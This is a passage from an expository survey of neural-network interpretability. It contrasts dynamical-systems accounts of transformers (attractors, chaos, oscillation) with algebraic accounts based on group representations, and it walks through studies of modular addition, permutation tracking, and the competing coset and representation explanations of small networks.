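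This test is more informative than a plot of shrinking distances because it shows whether the remaining differences affect the model's answers. It also shows that a model can do well without converging, since the fixed-pass model scored 50.6% when it could use the full record of its passes. Even in Huginn, some tokens later in the sequence converged before earlier ones, and a token's position was a poor predictor of how many passes it needed.

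### Layers as time

The case for attractors is weaker in an ordinary transformer. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B before each attention step and each MLP in all 32 layers, at the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages.

Fernando and Guitchounts plotted each of the residual stream's 4,096 coordinates against its rate of change across layers. The curves turned about 10.7 times on average, compared with almost none when they shuffled the layers. They liken these curves to unstable periodic orbits. The control shows that the order of the layers matters, but the data are not enough to support the comparison with orbits. On such a plot, a value moves right while rising and left while falling, so any value that repeatedly rises and falls will trace loops. A periodic orbit also requires a rule that repeats, but each layer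 applies a different one.

The perturbation experiment is better evidence of self-correction. For one prompt, the researchers replaced the activations at a chosen layer with points from a grid, then followed the trajectories through the later layers. After replacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, the trajectories tended to return towards the original path. After replacements at layer 0, they often ended far away, and replacements at layer 31 left almost no computation for recovery. However, the grid covered only the two directions in which activations vary most. Each replacement also discarded everything outside those directions, so the model may respond differently to the small errors that occur in normal use.

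*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) measured the effect of very small changes by computing exact Jacobians for three models. Multiplying these matrices together shows how a change at the first layer affects the last. In Llama, about seven of the 4,096 possible directions dominated the result. In OLMo, the number fell from about 326 before training to about 42 after it, so training produced most of the narrowing.

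To find the cause, they removed the part of the Jacobians that lets one direction feed into another, while keeping the eigenvalues the same. The count for Llama rose from about 7 to 45, so eigenvalues alone don't explain how a transformer treats small errors, even though they work well near a single fixed point. This experiment changed the linear approximation, not the running model, so it doesn't show what would happen to the model's text. The count is also relative. A value of seven means that a few directions matter far more than the rest, but changes in the other directions may not have shrunk.

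*Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (Chytas and Singh, 2026) compares the activations of many prompts about the same subject. Questions about Gandalf and Mount Doom share few words, but at layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B their activations lay close together and apart from those for *Star Wars* or *Harry Potter*. For programming languages, the clusters appeared at layer 19. Chytas and Singh propose that the layers act like repeated contractions that pull related prompts towards an attractor.

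Their method doesn't test that proposal. They estimate the attractor by averaging the prompts' activations, which can be done for any set of prompts. They also fit a single map, repeated several times, to the change between the first layer and the layer where activations cluster. They require this map to contract, so it has a stable fixed point whether or not the model has anything like one. A stronger test would push an activation out of its cluster and check whether the later layers bring it back.

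The averages are still useful. Chytas and Singh used them to block questions about fictional authors that a model was supposed to forget. In the hardest version of the test, they could block more than 90% of those questions while the model still performed well on other material. The clusters are therefore easy to recognise, but they would be just as easy to recognise if the layers simply sorted prompts by subject.

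### Generated text as time

A chaotic system stays within bounds but magnifies tiny differences. If two trajectories start a distance d₀ apart, the distance after t steps is roughly

d(t) ≈ d₀e^(λt)

until it reaches the limits of the system. The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent, and a positive value is the usual sign of chaos.

Jaca and colleagues looked for this pattern in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek's R1. They added tiny random changes to the prompt's vectors, then generated text by always taking the most likely next token, so that no randomness entered later. In about 90% of cases, the altered and unaltered runs began with identical text, and the distance between their activations sometimes shrank. Once the runs differed by a token, they quickly separated.

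Jaca and colleagues interpret this as a signature of chaos, but they acknowledge that the distance grows in jumps and that exponential curves generally fit it poorly. The jumps have a simpler explanation. The altered prompt stays in the context, so it slightly affects every token choice. Sooner or later two tokens will be almost tied, and that slight effect will be enough to reverse their order. The text is sensitive to the prompt, but the difference inside the model need not have been growing.

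The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that limited how many previous tokens attention could read. When each token could attend only to itself, the runs never separated. They separated almost at once with very short windows, and after a delay with long ones. With intermediate windows, the runs produced identical text until the altered prompt was outside the window, and they never separated after that. The experiment shows that attention carries the disturbance forward. It also counts against chaos at intermediate window lengths, because any trace of the disturbance left in later activations never grew enough to change the text.

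*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) reports that reasoning oscillates instead of flowing smoothly towards an attractor. Anderson recorded the final-layer state at each generated token in two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, as they worked on law, science, code and mathematics. Anderson then measured the cosine of the angle between each step from one state to the next and the step that followed it. A cosine of 1 means the two steps had the same direction, and −1 means the second completely reversed the direction of the first. The average was about −0.4 in every subject and at both model sizes.

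The cosine between consecutive steps should be negative even if the states do not oscillate. Suppose each state is an independent random draw around a fixed average, with variance σ². The middle state ends one step and begins the next, so the average product of the two steps is −σ². Each step has an average squared length of 2σ², which gives a cosine of about −0.5. If neighbouring states have a correlation of 0.2, and states two tokens apart have a correlation of 0.04, the cosine is about −0.4. Anderson's value is therefore compatible with final-layer states that carry little over from one token to the next, which is plausible because the final layer has to predict a different token each time.

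Anderson suggests that the oscillation comes from attention and the MLPs pushing in opposite directions. But those components alternate through the layers, while the measurement compares tokens, and the model runs through all its layers between one token and the next. Testing the explanation would require changing attention or the MLPs and measuring the cosine again.

These reports of attractors, chaos and oscillation conflict less than the terms suggest. Activations for related prompts can converge over the layers while small differences still change which token the model picks. The studies that disturb a state and follow it through the layers roughly agree. Jaca and colleagues found that small disturbances grew in the first few layers, levelled off, and shrank near the end. Fernando and Guitchounts found that trajectories went astray from layer 0 but recovered from the middle layers. The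 disagreement is mainly over whether the terms from dynamical systems theory apply.

### What a trajectory leaves out

Treating a network as a dynamical system is most useful for studying how long information lasts, how errors spread, and what happens if the network keeps running. The line of fixed points predicts that a sentiment network will remember an early word, and the value of ρ predicts whether a looped model will tolerate extra passes. A circuit diagram or a transition table would not usually include either.

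A dynamical description is much less informative about which symbols or rules a network uses. A review that praises the food and criticizes the service can leave a sentiment network at the same point on its line as a review that does the reverse, because the position gives only the total. Driscoll and colleagues could tell that a ring stored a direction because they had designed the task. In a looped language model, researchers can see that the state has settled without knowing what the model computed on the way. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed on whether such a model's passes correspond to steps in a hidden chain of reasoning.

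Measurements of how activations change have the same limitation when they are used to predict success. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) found that in reasoning models, the size of changes in the activations predicted whether an answer was correct much better than the direction of those changes did. A monitor could use the size of the changes to flag a doubtful answer, but someone would still have to find the mistaken step.

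## What becomes visible when a network is treated as algebra?

An algebraic description of a network starts with the rule for combining inputs, which a dynamical description leaves out. If the inputs form a group under this rule, mathematicians have already classified the ways to write that group as matrices, so researchers know what to look for before they examine the network.

### Groups and their matrices

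The hours on a clock form a group, as the numbers +1 and −1 do in the parity example. Adding 12 changes nothing, and adding 7 undoes adding 5. The clock group is the cyclic group C₁₂, and the parity group is C₂. In a cyclic group the order of the inputs doesn't matter, but with permutations it usually does. If three books stand in the order ABC, swapping the first two and then the last two gives BCA, while doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB. The six rearrangements of three objects form the group S₃, and the 120 rearrangements of five objects form S₅.

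A group representation assigns each element a matrix, so that combining elements becomes multiplying matrices. On the clock, *h* hours can become a rotation by 30*h* degrees:

ρ(h) = [ cos 30h°, −sin 30h° ; sin 30h°, cos 30h° ]

Multiplying ρ(5) by ρ(9) gives ρ(14), which equals ρ(2) because a full turn changes nothing. A group can have several representations. For example, rotating by 150 degrees per hour also works, since twelve hours then make exactly five full turns. The number of full turns in twelve hours is the frequency, *k*.

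### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means finding the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low for thousands of training passes before rising to nearly 100%. This delayed jump is known as grokking.

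Nanda and colleagues concluded that the trained network adds by rotating. For numbers *a* and *b* and modulus *p*, it works in three steps:

1. The embedding places *a* and *b* on a circle at angles 2πka/p and 2πkb/p, and stores the cosine and sine of each angle.
2. Attention and the MLP multiply these values to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle. For example, cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
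3. The output layer gives each candidate answer *c* the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is highest when *c* is correct.

To add 5 and 9 on a 12-hour clock with *k* = 1, the network would place them at 150 and 270 degrees. The angles sum to 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The table shows the scores for this sum at two frequencies.

| Candidate answer | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 5 | Total |
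|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 or 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 or 10 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 7 or 9 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With one frequency, the neighbouring answers score almost as high as the correct one. Adding the second frequency cancels their scores and leaves the best wrong answer with half the correct total. The problem is worse modulo 113. At *k* = 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, but at *k* = 35 it scores −0.990. An answer off by 16 scores well at both frequencies, but a third, *k* = 52, lowers its total. The network used five frequencies in all.

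The evidence for this account came from the network's activations and from interventions. Of the 512 MLP neurons, 433 had more than 85% of their variation explained by a single frequency. A sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores increased the error sharply, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%. Four networks trained from different random starting weights used the same method with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed between networks.

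The account also explained the delayed jump in accuracy. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network performed at each stage of training with only the five frequencies left in its output. They needed the algebra to know which frequencies to keep. The rotation method developed steadily between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. Accuracy jumped afterwards, as a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

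### From clocks to other groups

Algebra can show that two tasks that look different are the same. For example, multiplying nonzero numbers modulo 7 is equivalent to adding on a six-hour clock. The powers of 3 modulo 7, from 3⁰ to 3⁵, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, which are all the nonzero remainders, so we can multiply two remainders by adding their exponents. Multiplying 2 by 6 is multiplying 3² by 3³, which gives 3⁵, or 5. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) notes that nonzero multiplication modulo 113 works the same way on a clock with 112 positions, so it can also be described using rotations. The method also applies beyond transformers that read symbols. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown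 as pictures.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the rotation method to any finite group. According to the paper, the network turns *a* and *b* into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each candidate *c* by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). For a rotation of the plane by θ, the trace is 2 cos θ, so the clock's cosine scores are a special case.

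This method always gives the right answer if the representation gives every element a different matrix. The matrices can be chosen to preserve lengths, so no diagonal entry exceeds 1. The trace of such a d × d matrix is then at most d, and only the identity matrix reaches that value. If *c* = *ab*, the product is the identity matrix, and no other candidate can tie because each element has a different matrix. For S₅, this argument covers all 14,400 pairs of permutations at once.

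In a network trained on S₅, two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the output scores. One is the parity of a permutation, which is +1 if the permutation takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The other represents each permutation as a 4 × 4 matrix. Networks trained on various groups all used representations, but the choice, number and order of the ones they learned varied from run to run. The algebra therefore gives the possible components but doesn't predict which ones a given network will use. Researchers have since proposed rival accounts of how such networks combine their inputs, for addition and for other groups.

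### Combining a long sequence in a few layers

The tasks so far combine two elements, but tracking a changing situation means combining a long sequence of updates. Group operations are associative, meaning (ab)c = a(bc), so a network can combine updates in pairs, as the tree of XOR gates did for parity. Eight updates then take three rounds instead of seven steps. A sequence of *n* updates needs about log₂ *n* rounds, so 100 updates need seven. Computer scientists call this procedure an associative scan.

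*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* proved that a transformer can use this method for any finite automaton, even one whose updates don't form a group. The method combines updates rather than states. For example, suppose a light has three possible inputs, "on", "off" and "toggle". "Toggle" followed by "on" has the same effect as "on", and "on" followed by "toggle" has the same effect as "off". These results hold whether the light starts on or off, so different parts of the network can combine the updates from different stretches of the input at the same time.

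Some automata need even fewer layers. Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved in 1965 that one can build any finite automaton from a cascade of simple parts, in which each part reads the input and the states of the parts before it. Each part is either a group that does not break down into smaller groups or a reset, a memory cell that either keeps its value or overwrites it. In the light example, "toggle" belongs to the group C₂, and "on" and "off" are resets.

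The group S₃ also describes the ways of turning and flipping an equilateral triangle, and it breaks down into two counters. The first counts flips modulo 2, which shows whether the triangle is face up or face down. The second counts turns modulo 3, adding 1 for each turn when the triangle is face up and subtracting 1 when it is face down. For the sequence turn, flip, turn, the second counter goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0, and the triangle ends face down. As with parity, attention can do each count in a fixed number of layers.

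The same is true of every automaton whose groups are solvable, meaning that they break down into counters like these. The smallest group that isn't solvable is A₅, the group of 60 even permutations of five objects. It can't be broken down into smaller groups, and the result of combining its permutations depends on their order, so no cascade of counters can reproduce it.

David Barrington proved in the 1980s that multiplying a sequence of elements from any non-solvable group is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve in logarithmic depth. If the constant-depth threshold circuits of TC⁰ could compute these products, they could solve everything in NC¹. Most theorists expect that they can't, but *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) treats this as a conjecture. The permutations of five objects form a non-solvable group, so multiplying them is a standard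 test of whether a model is limited by its depth.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* also reports training transformers with up to 16 layers on sequences of 100 symbols from 19 automata. For every finite automaton, including those for A₅ and S₅, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy. This doesn't conflict with the conjecture, because the conjecture concerns sequences of every length. Accuracy fell on longer sequences and on strings with unusual numbers of 1s. The paper does not claim that the trained networks used the constructions in its proofs, so it remained unclear what they had learned.

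### How language models track permutations

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to report the arrangement of three or five objects after each step in a series of permutations. For each task, they generated a million sequences of 100 permutations and kept a tenth for analysis. Most of their experiments started from Pythia-160M, a small model already trained on ordinary text.

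They considered four methods the model might use and worked out what pattern each would produce in its activations. In one test, a form of activation patching, they changed the first permutation in a sequence, ran the model on the altered version, and restored the original activations at a chosen layer for every position up to a certain one. If the original answer returned, information about the first permutation had not yet moved past that position. They also trained linear probes to read the current arrangement and its parity from each layer.

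| Method | How far information from the start moves | What probes can read |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | one more position per layer | the arrangement, for one more position per layer |
| Fully parallel | the whole sequence within a fixed number of layers | the arrangement and its parity everywhere after those layers |
| Associative scan | about twice as far with each layer | the arrangement, for about twice as many positions with each layer |
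| Parity, then scan | parity moves everywhere early, the rest about twice as far with each layer | parity everywhere early, then the arrangement as in a scan |

The models fell into two clusters, one matching the associative scan and the other matching parity followed by a scan. Li and colleagues found no evidence of the other two methods. Because S₃ has a fully parallel solution, this result shows that training does not always produce the shallowest method the algebra allows.

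The two clusters differed on several measurements. In the parity-first models trained on S₃, the clearest "parity head" attended significantly more to odd permutations than to even ones at 90.1% of the sequence lengths tested. No head in a scan model exceeded 3.3%. For S₅, the figures were 83.6% and 5.9%. In the parity-first S₃ models, a probe at about the second layer gave the correct arrangement a probability of about one third, as expected if that layer encoded only the parity, which leaves three possible arrangements. As sequences grew longer, these models began to get the arrangement wrong before the parity, while the scan models began to fail on both at the same length. The scan models also generally stayed accurate on longer sequences.

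The order of the training data alone could determine which method a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two methods. Pythia models tended to learn the scan if they had already been trained on text and the parity-first method if they had not. When Li and colleagues first trained Pythia models to predict parity, even those that would otherwise have learned the scan learned the parity-first method.

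Li and colleagues caution that these signatures are necessary for each method but not sufficient. They show how far information has travelled and what a probe can read, but not that each layer multiplies permutations. The parity-first models seemed to work out the rest of the arrangement by a brittle method that may rely on memorisation, so the algebra describes how they compute parity better than how they compute the rest.

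### Partly learned solutions

A network that has learned only part of a task is awkward to describe with an exact rule, but sometimes the part it has learned is itself a group. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained transformers to report the running product of a sequence of group elements. One group was A₄, the 12 even permutations of four objects, which divide into three classes of four. The classes of two permutations determine the class of their product, and the classes combine like the numbers 0, 1 and 2 under addition modulo 3.

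From the 17th position onwards, the network identified the correct class 99.96% of the time but the correct permutation only 24.98% of the time. It had learned the clock and was guessing among the four members of each class. The same calculation predicted the accuracy for other groups without any adjustable number:

| Group | Elements | Class size | Predicted accuracy within the correct class | Measured accuracy |
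|---|---|---|---|---|
| D₄ | 8 | 2 | 50% | 49.95–50.05% |
| A₄ | 12 | 4 | 25% | 25.00–25.02% |
| SL(2,3) | 24 | 8 | 12.5% | 12.45–12.49% |
| S₄ | 24 | 12 | 8.33% | 8.30–8.36% |

Zhang and Li proved that a model that counts its inputs and ignores their order can always recover exactly these classes. Shuffling the earlier inputs barely changed the networks' predictions, which supports the explanation that the networks work this way. They had found a nearly perfect solution to a simpler task, even though their accuracy on the original task was only 25%.

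A₅ has no classes that combine in this way, but recurrent networks still learned it in stages. Partway through training, they tracked where two of the five objects had gone. There are 20 possible pairs of locations, and each is consistent with three even permutations. A network that reads one update at a time can track the two objects without knowing the full permutation, because their current locations and the next update determine where they go next. In four of the six networks, the average activations for the 20 pairs of locations lay almost exactly at the corners of a dodecahedron, a solid with 12 pentagonal faces.

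Zhang and Li then copied only the few directions that held this pattern from a donor sequence into another sequence. For the next 50 positions, the predictions followed the donor sequence's two objects 90.0–99.9% of the time. This result is much stronger evidence than the shape alone, since it shows that the network uses those directions to keep track of the objects.

Some partial solutions may not fit any single group operation. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) found signs that transformers learn largely separate solutions on S₅ for different sequence lengths. For a task such as summarising an article, nobody knows of a group to start from. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures apply only to small networks on one algorithmic task.

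### Predictions across tasks

Where a task does have a known structure, the algebra can predict how hard it will be before anyone trains a model on it. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) uses the Krohn–Rhodes decomposition to rank the ways a program can change its variables:

| Update | Example | Parts required |
|---|---|---|
| Write once | x = 4, never changed | switches that cannot be undone |
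| Overwrite | x = 4, later x = 2 | resets |
| Update from its own value | x = x + 5, modulo some number | resets and modular counters |
| Exchange | swap x and y | with five or more variables, groups that counters cannot build |

The study trained models on 8 to 256 updates and tested them on up to 64,000. Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent design, solved the first three kinds at every length. Transformers learned the first two at the training lengths but did not fully learn swaps even there. These results broadly match the ranking, with two surprises. Transformers lost accuracy on long write-once sequences, although in theory they can represent a solution for every length. Gated DeltaNet also handled the third kind when its multipliers could not be negative. Grazzi and colleagues had proved this impossible for a task of that kind, but their proof assumed exact arithmetic, and the new paper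 shows that rounding can make such a solution possible.

Four leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, did well on the first two kinds of update. On the last two, their accuracy fell to chance once inputs reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The algebraic ranking was therefore informative about much larger models too, but it doesn't account for how a problem is written. Smaller pretrained models were nearly perfect on write-once sequences in a familiar benchmark format but did little better than chance when the same sequences were written as spreadsheet edits.

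## Why did researchers give different accounts of the same small networks?

In 2023 and 2024, three teams trained the same kind of small network to multiply permutations and gave conflicting accounts of how it works. All three teams used algebra, knew every correct answer and could inspect every weight. A finding can therefore depend on the specific concepts researchers use within a framework, as well as on the framework itself.

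The network takes two permutations of five objects, x and y, and gives a score to each of the 120 possible answers, z. Each hidden neuron adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y and applies ReLU. The output layer multiplies the result by a weight for each z and sums over the neurons. Leaving out a constant for each z, this gives:

score(z) = Σ out(z) · ReLU(left(x) + right(y))

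The architecture fixes this formula, so nobody disputed it. The teams disagreed about the patterns that training produced in *left*, *right* and *out*, and about how the neurons work together.

### Composition by representations

Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the network combines permutations by multiplying the matrices that represent them. Their main network used parity and the 4 × 4 matrices of the "standard" representation. Together these have 17 entries, and the input weights used only 17 of the 120 available dimensions.

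They also recovered the product's matrix from the hidden layer almost exactly. Removing the part that carried the standard matrix of the product raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than random guessing (about 4.8). Removing the parts that carried the separate inputs made no difference.

The weak point of this account was that it did not explain how neurons multiply 4 × 4 matrices when each neuron can only add its two inputs and apply ReLU. In the neurons for the standard representation, the product explained only 11% of the variation, the separate inputs explained 77%, and the remaining 12% matched nothing in the account. Chughtai and colleagues suggested that this remainder was a by-product of multiplying with ReLU.

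### Coset circuits

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied the same task and architecture. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for parity, and explained the networks through cosets instead.

A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group. There are 120 ways to shuffle five books on a shelf, and the 24 that leave the first book in place form a subgroup. Its cosets are blocks of the same size, such as the 24 shuffles that move that book to the second position and the 24 that move it to the third. A coset circuit treats all the shuffles in a block alike.

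Suppose the network must compute whether the book in place 1 ends up in place 5 after two shuffles. The first shuffle moves that book to place j, and the second moves the book in place k to place 5. The book from place 1 therefore reaches place 5 only if j and k are the same. A neuron can test this by assigning the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places and subtracting the value for k from the value for j.

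| j | k | Difference | After ReLU | Does the book reach place 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | no |
| 4 | 2 | −4 | 0 | no |

In the last row, ReLU outputs zero despite the mismatch, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. When either neuron is active, the output weights lower the score of every answer that puts this book in place 5. Together, the checks for all 25 combinations of starting place and final place single out one permutation.

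Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects, which form the group S₅. For each neuron, they searched all 156 subgroups of S₅ for the one whose cosets best accounted for the neuron's values. Most neurons hardly varied within a coset. Removing the neurons that did not fit this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks.

They also tested the mechanism by intervening on the network. Reversing the sign of one input to the neurons reduced accuracy to 0%, but reversing both left it at 100%, as expected if the neurons check whether two values cancel. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which lets one neuron compute what a pair computes with ReLU, cut the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Stander and colleagues argued that composition by representations does not predict this improvement.

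### Why the evidence fitted both accounts

The two accounts predict nearly the same scores. In Chughtai and colleagues' account, a candidate's score is the trace of a matrix that compares it with the correct answer. For the standard representation, this trace equals the number of places where the two permutations agree, minus one. In the coset account, a candidate would lose one point for each place where it disagrees with the correct answer, if every check gave only a yes or no.

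| Places where the candidate agrees with the answer | Score from the trace | Score from coset checks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | −3 |
| 0 | −1 | −5 |

The two scores always differ by 4, and adding the same number to every candidate's score doesn't change the network's answer. Stander and colleagues proved more generally that the number of cosets two permutations share correlates with the trace. A linear map can also turn such scores back into the product's matrix, so recovering that matrix from the hidden layer doesn't show that the network multiplied matrices.

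The interventions were not decisive either. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated them on a network that the coset account could not describe, and the results went in the same direction (*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, 2024). Successful interventions were therefore only weak evidence for cosets, although a failed one would have been strong evidence against them.

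### A small set of vectors

Wu and colleagues found that the matrices permute a small set of learned vectors, a structure that both earlier teams had overlooked. For example, each rotation or reflection that maps a tetrahedron onto itself rearranges its four corners, and networks trained on permutations of four objects had these corners in their weights. For five objects, the standard matrices permute five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, which correspond to the five places on the shelf.

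Each neuron uses a pair of vectors from this set, u and v. All the neurons in a circuit also share one further vector, w. Up to scaling, the weights are:

left(x) = uᵀρ(x)w

right(y) = −wᵀρ(y)v

out(z) = −uᵀρ(z)v

Each expression multiplies a vector, a matrix and another vector to give a single number. The circuit has neurons for all 25 pairs of vectors, so its total score is:

score(z) = −Σ uᵀρ(z)v · ReLU(uᵀρ(x)w − wᵀρ(y)v)

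Because ρ(x) and ρ(y) only rearrange the set, we can write u as ρ(x)u′ and v as ρ(y⁻¹)v′, where u′ and v′ are also in the set. The sum still includes every pair once, in a different order, and the inputs disappear from the ReLU:

score(z) = −Σ u′ᵀρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)v′ · ReLU(wᵀu′ − wᵀv′)

The inputs and the candidate now appear only in the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when z = xy. A circuit that solves one pair of permutations therefore solves all 14,400.

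The formula also shows why the correct answer gets the highest score. Terms in which u′ and v′ are the same vector disappear, because the ReLU's input is zero. If the five vectors have length 1, the product of any two different ones is −1/4. Because of the minus sign in front, all the remaining active terms raise the correct answer's score. For a wrong candidate, the matrix moves some vectors onto others in the set. The product for such a pair is 1, so the term lowers the score if it is active. At least one such term is active as long as w gives the five vectors different values.

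Those values, wᵀu for each of the five vectors, correspond to 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the coset example. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's weights have this form if and only if they are constant on cosets and come from a single representation that does not split into smaller ones. Both earlier teams had therefore described individual neurons correctly but missed how the neurons fit together, including that every neuron in a circuit uses the same w.

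The new account also explained why the networks Chughtai and colleagues trained learned the standard representation much more often than another with matrices of the same size, a question they had left open. The standard representation permutes a set of five vectors, so it needs 25 neurons, while the other needs 100 because the smallest set it permutes has ten vectors.

Later theory supports part of this account. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, proved that under idealised training each neuron settles on a single representation (together with its mirror image, if it has one), and that the neuron's three sets of weights share vectors in the same pattern as u, v and w above. The theorem applies to any finite group, but only to networks that square their inputs instead of using ReLU and that train on every pair.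 It does not require u and v to come from a small set, so it supports describing these networks in terms of representations but does not explain why cosets appear.

### Explanations tested by proof

Wu and colleagues wanted a stricter test than interventions, so they used a method that Gross and colleagues proposed in 2024. Researchers using this method turn an explanation into a program that proves a lower limit on a network's accuracy. The simplest such program tries every input, which requires no understanding of the network. A good explanation should let the program skip most of that work, so researchers judge an explanation by how quickly the program runs and how close the proven limit is to the true accuracy.

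For their own account, the program works in four steps:

1. It uses the explanation to build an idealised network that follows the formula exactly.
2. It runs the idealised network on one pair of permutations and measures how far the correct answer's score exceeds the next highest. The symmetry guarantees the same margin for every other pair.
3. It calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
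4. It counts the pairs for which the margin is larger than this difference. The real network must be correct on all of them.

The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong. If the idealised network is unlike the real one, the possible difference in step 3 is large, so the proven accuracy is lower.

They ran the program on 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input, and proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks. The difference is trivial here but grows with the number of permutations. Six objects have six times as many permutations as five, so with the same number of neurons, trying every input would take about 216 times as long, and the program about 36 times as long.

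For roughly half the networks, the program could prove only that accuracy was at least 0%. Many of these networks turned out not to fit the account. In some, w differed between neurons, and in others some pairs of vectors were missing. All the networks passed the two earlier teams' tests for individual neurons, so those tests had missed these gaps.

Neither earlier account alone produced a useful guarantee with less computation than trying every input. The program based on cosets gave a guarantee of 0% for every network, because knowing that a neuron is constant on cosets does not determine its values. Wu and colleagues note that this is weak evidence against cosets. They had to turn an informal explanation into a program themselves, and some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too pessimistic, so a low guarantee is much less informative than a high one.

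### The clock and the pizza

A similar dispute arose over modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) used the name "clock" for the rotation method that Nanda and colleagues had found. They reported that similar networks use another method, which they called the "pizza".

The pizza method averages the two points, which gives a midpoint inside the circle. On a 12-hour clock, several pairs of numbers add up to 2:

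| Pair | Angles | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 30° and 30° | 30° | 1 |
| 7 and 7 | 210° and 210° | 210° | 1 |
| 6 and 8 | 180° and 240° | 210° | 0.87 |
| 5 and 9 | 150° and 270° | 210° | 0.5 |
| 4 and 10 | 120° and 300° | none | 0 |

The midpoints all lie on one line through the centre. Doubling either direction of that line, 30° or 210°, gives 60°, which is 2 o'clock. The network has to find the line closest to the midpoint, as if the circle were cut into slices. The clock method has to multiply the coordinates of the two points, while the pizza method needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU.

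The two methods also give different scores. For numbers a and b, candidate c, modulus p and frequency k, the pizza score is the clock's cosine multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre:

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

A pizza network should therefore have low confidence in its answers for pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 4 and 10, while a clock network's confidence should be the same for every pair.

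Zhong and colleagues tested this with p = 59 on two one-layer transformers, one with ordinary attention and one that always gave the two numbers equal attention. When they reduced the equal-attention network's embeddings to one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%. With one circle, this network got 33% of sums right and failed on numbers that were nearly opposite each other on it. With three circles, it got 91% right, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another. The network with ordinary attention got every sum right with three circles.

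They then trained networks whose attention fell between the two kinds. As the learned part of the attention was made stronger, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at a higher strength. Some seemed to combine the two methods. Only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clean circles, so the two methods do not cover everything that training produced.

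### One template for both methods

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Numbers that leave the same remainder form a coset, and the answer is the only number in that range that belongs to both cosets.

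A prime such as 59 has no factors except 1 and itself, so McCracken and colleagues introduced approximate cosets. For example, a neuron with frequency 17 gives nearly the same value to 0, 7 and 52, because steps of 7 lead to neighbouring points on its circle. In their account, each frequency narrows the answer to one such group of neighbours, and the groups for several frequencies overlap most at the correct answer.

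They also proved how many frequencies are enough. Suppose the network picks m frequencies at random from those available for a modulus n and adds up one cosine for each. With probability at least ρ, the correct answer beats every other by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

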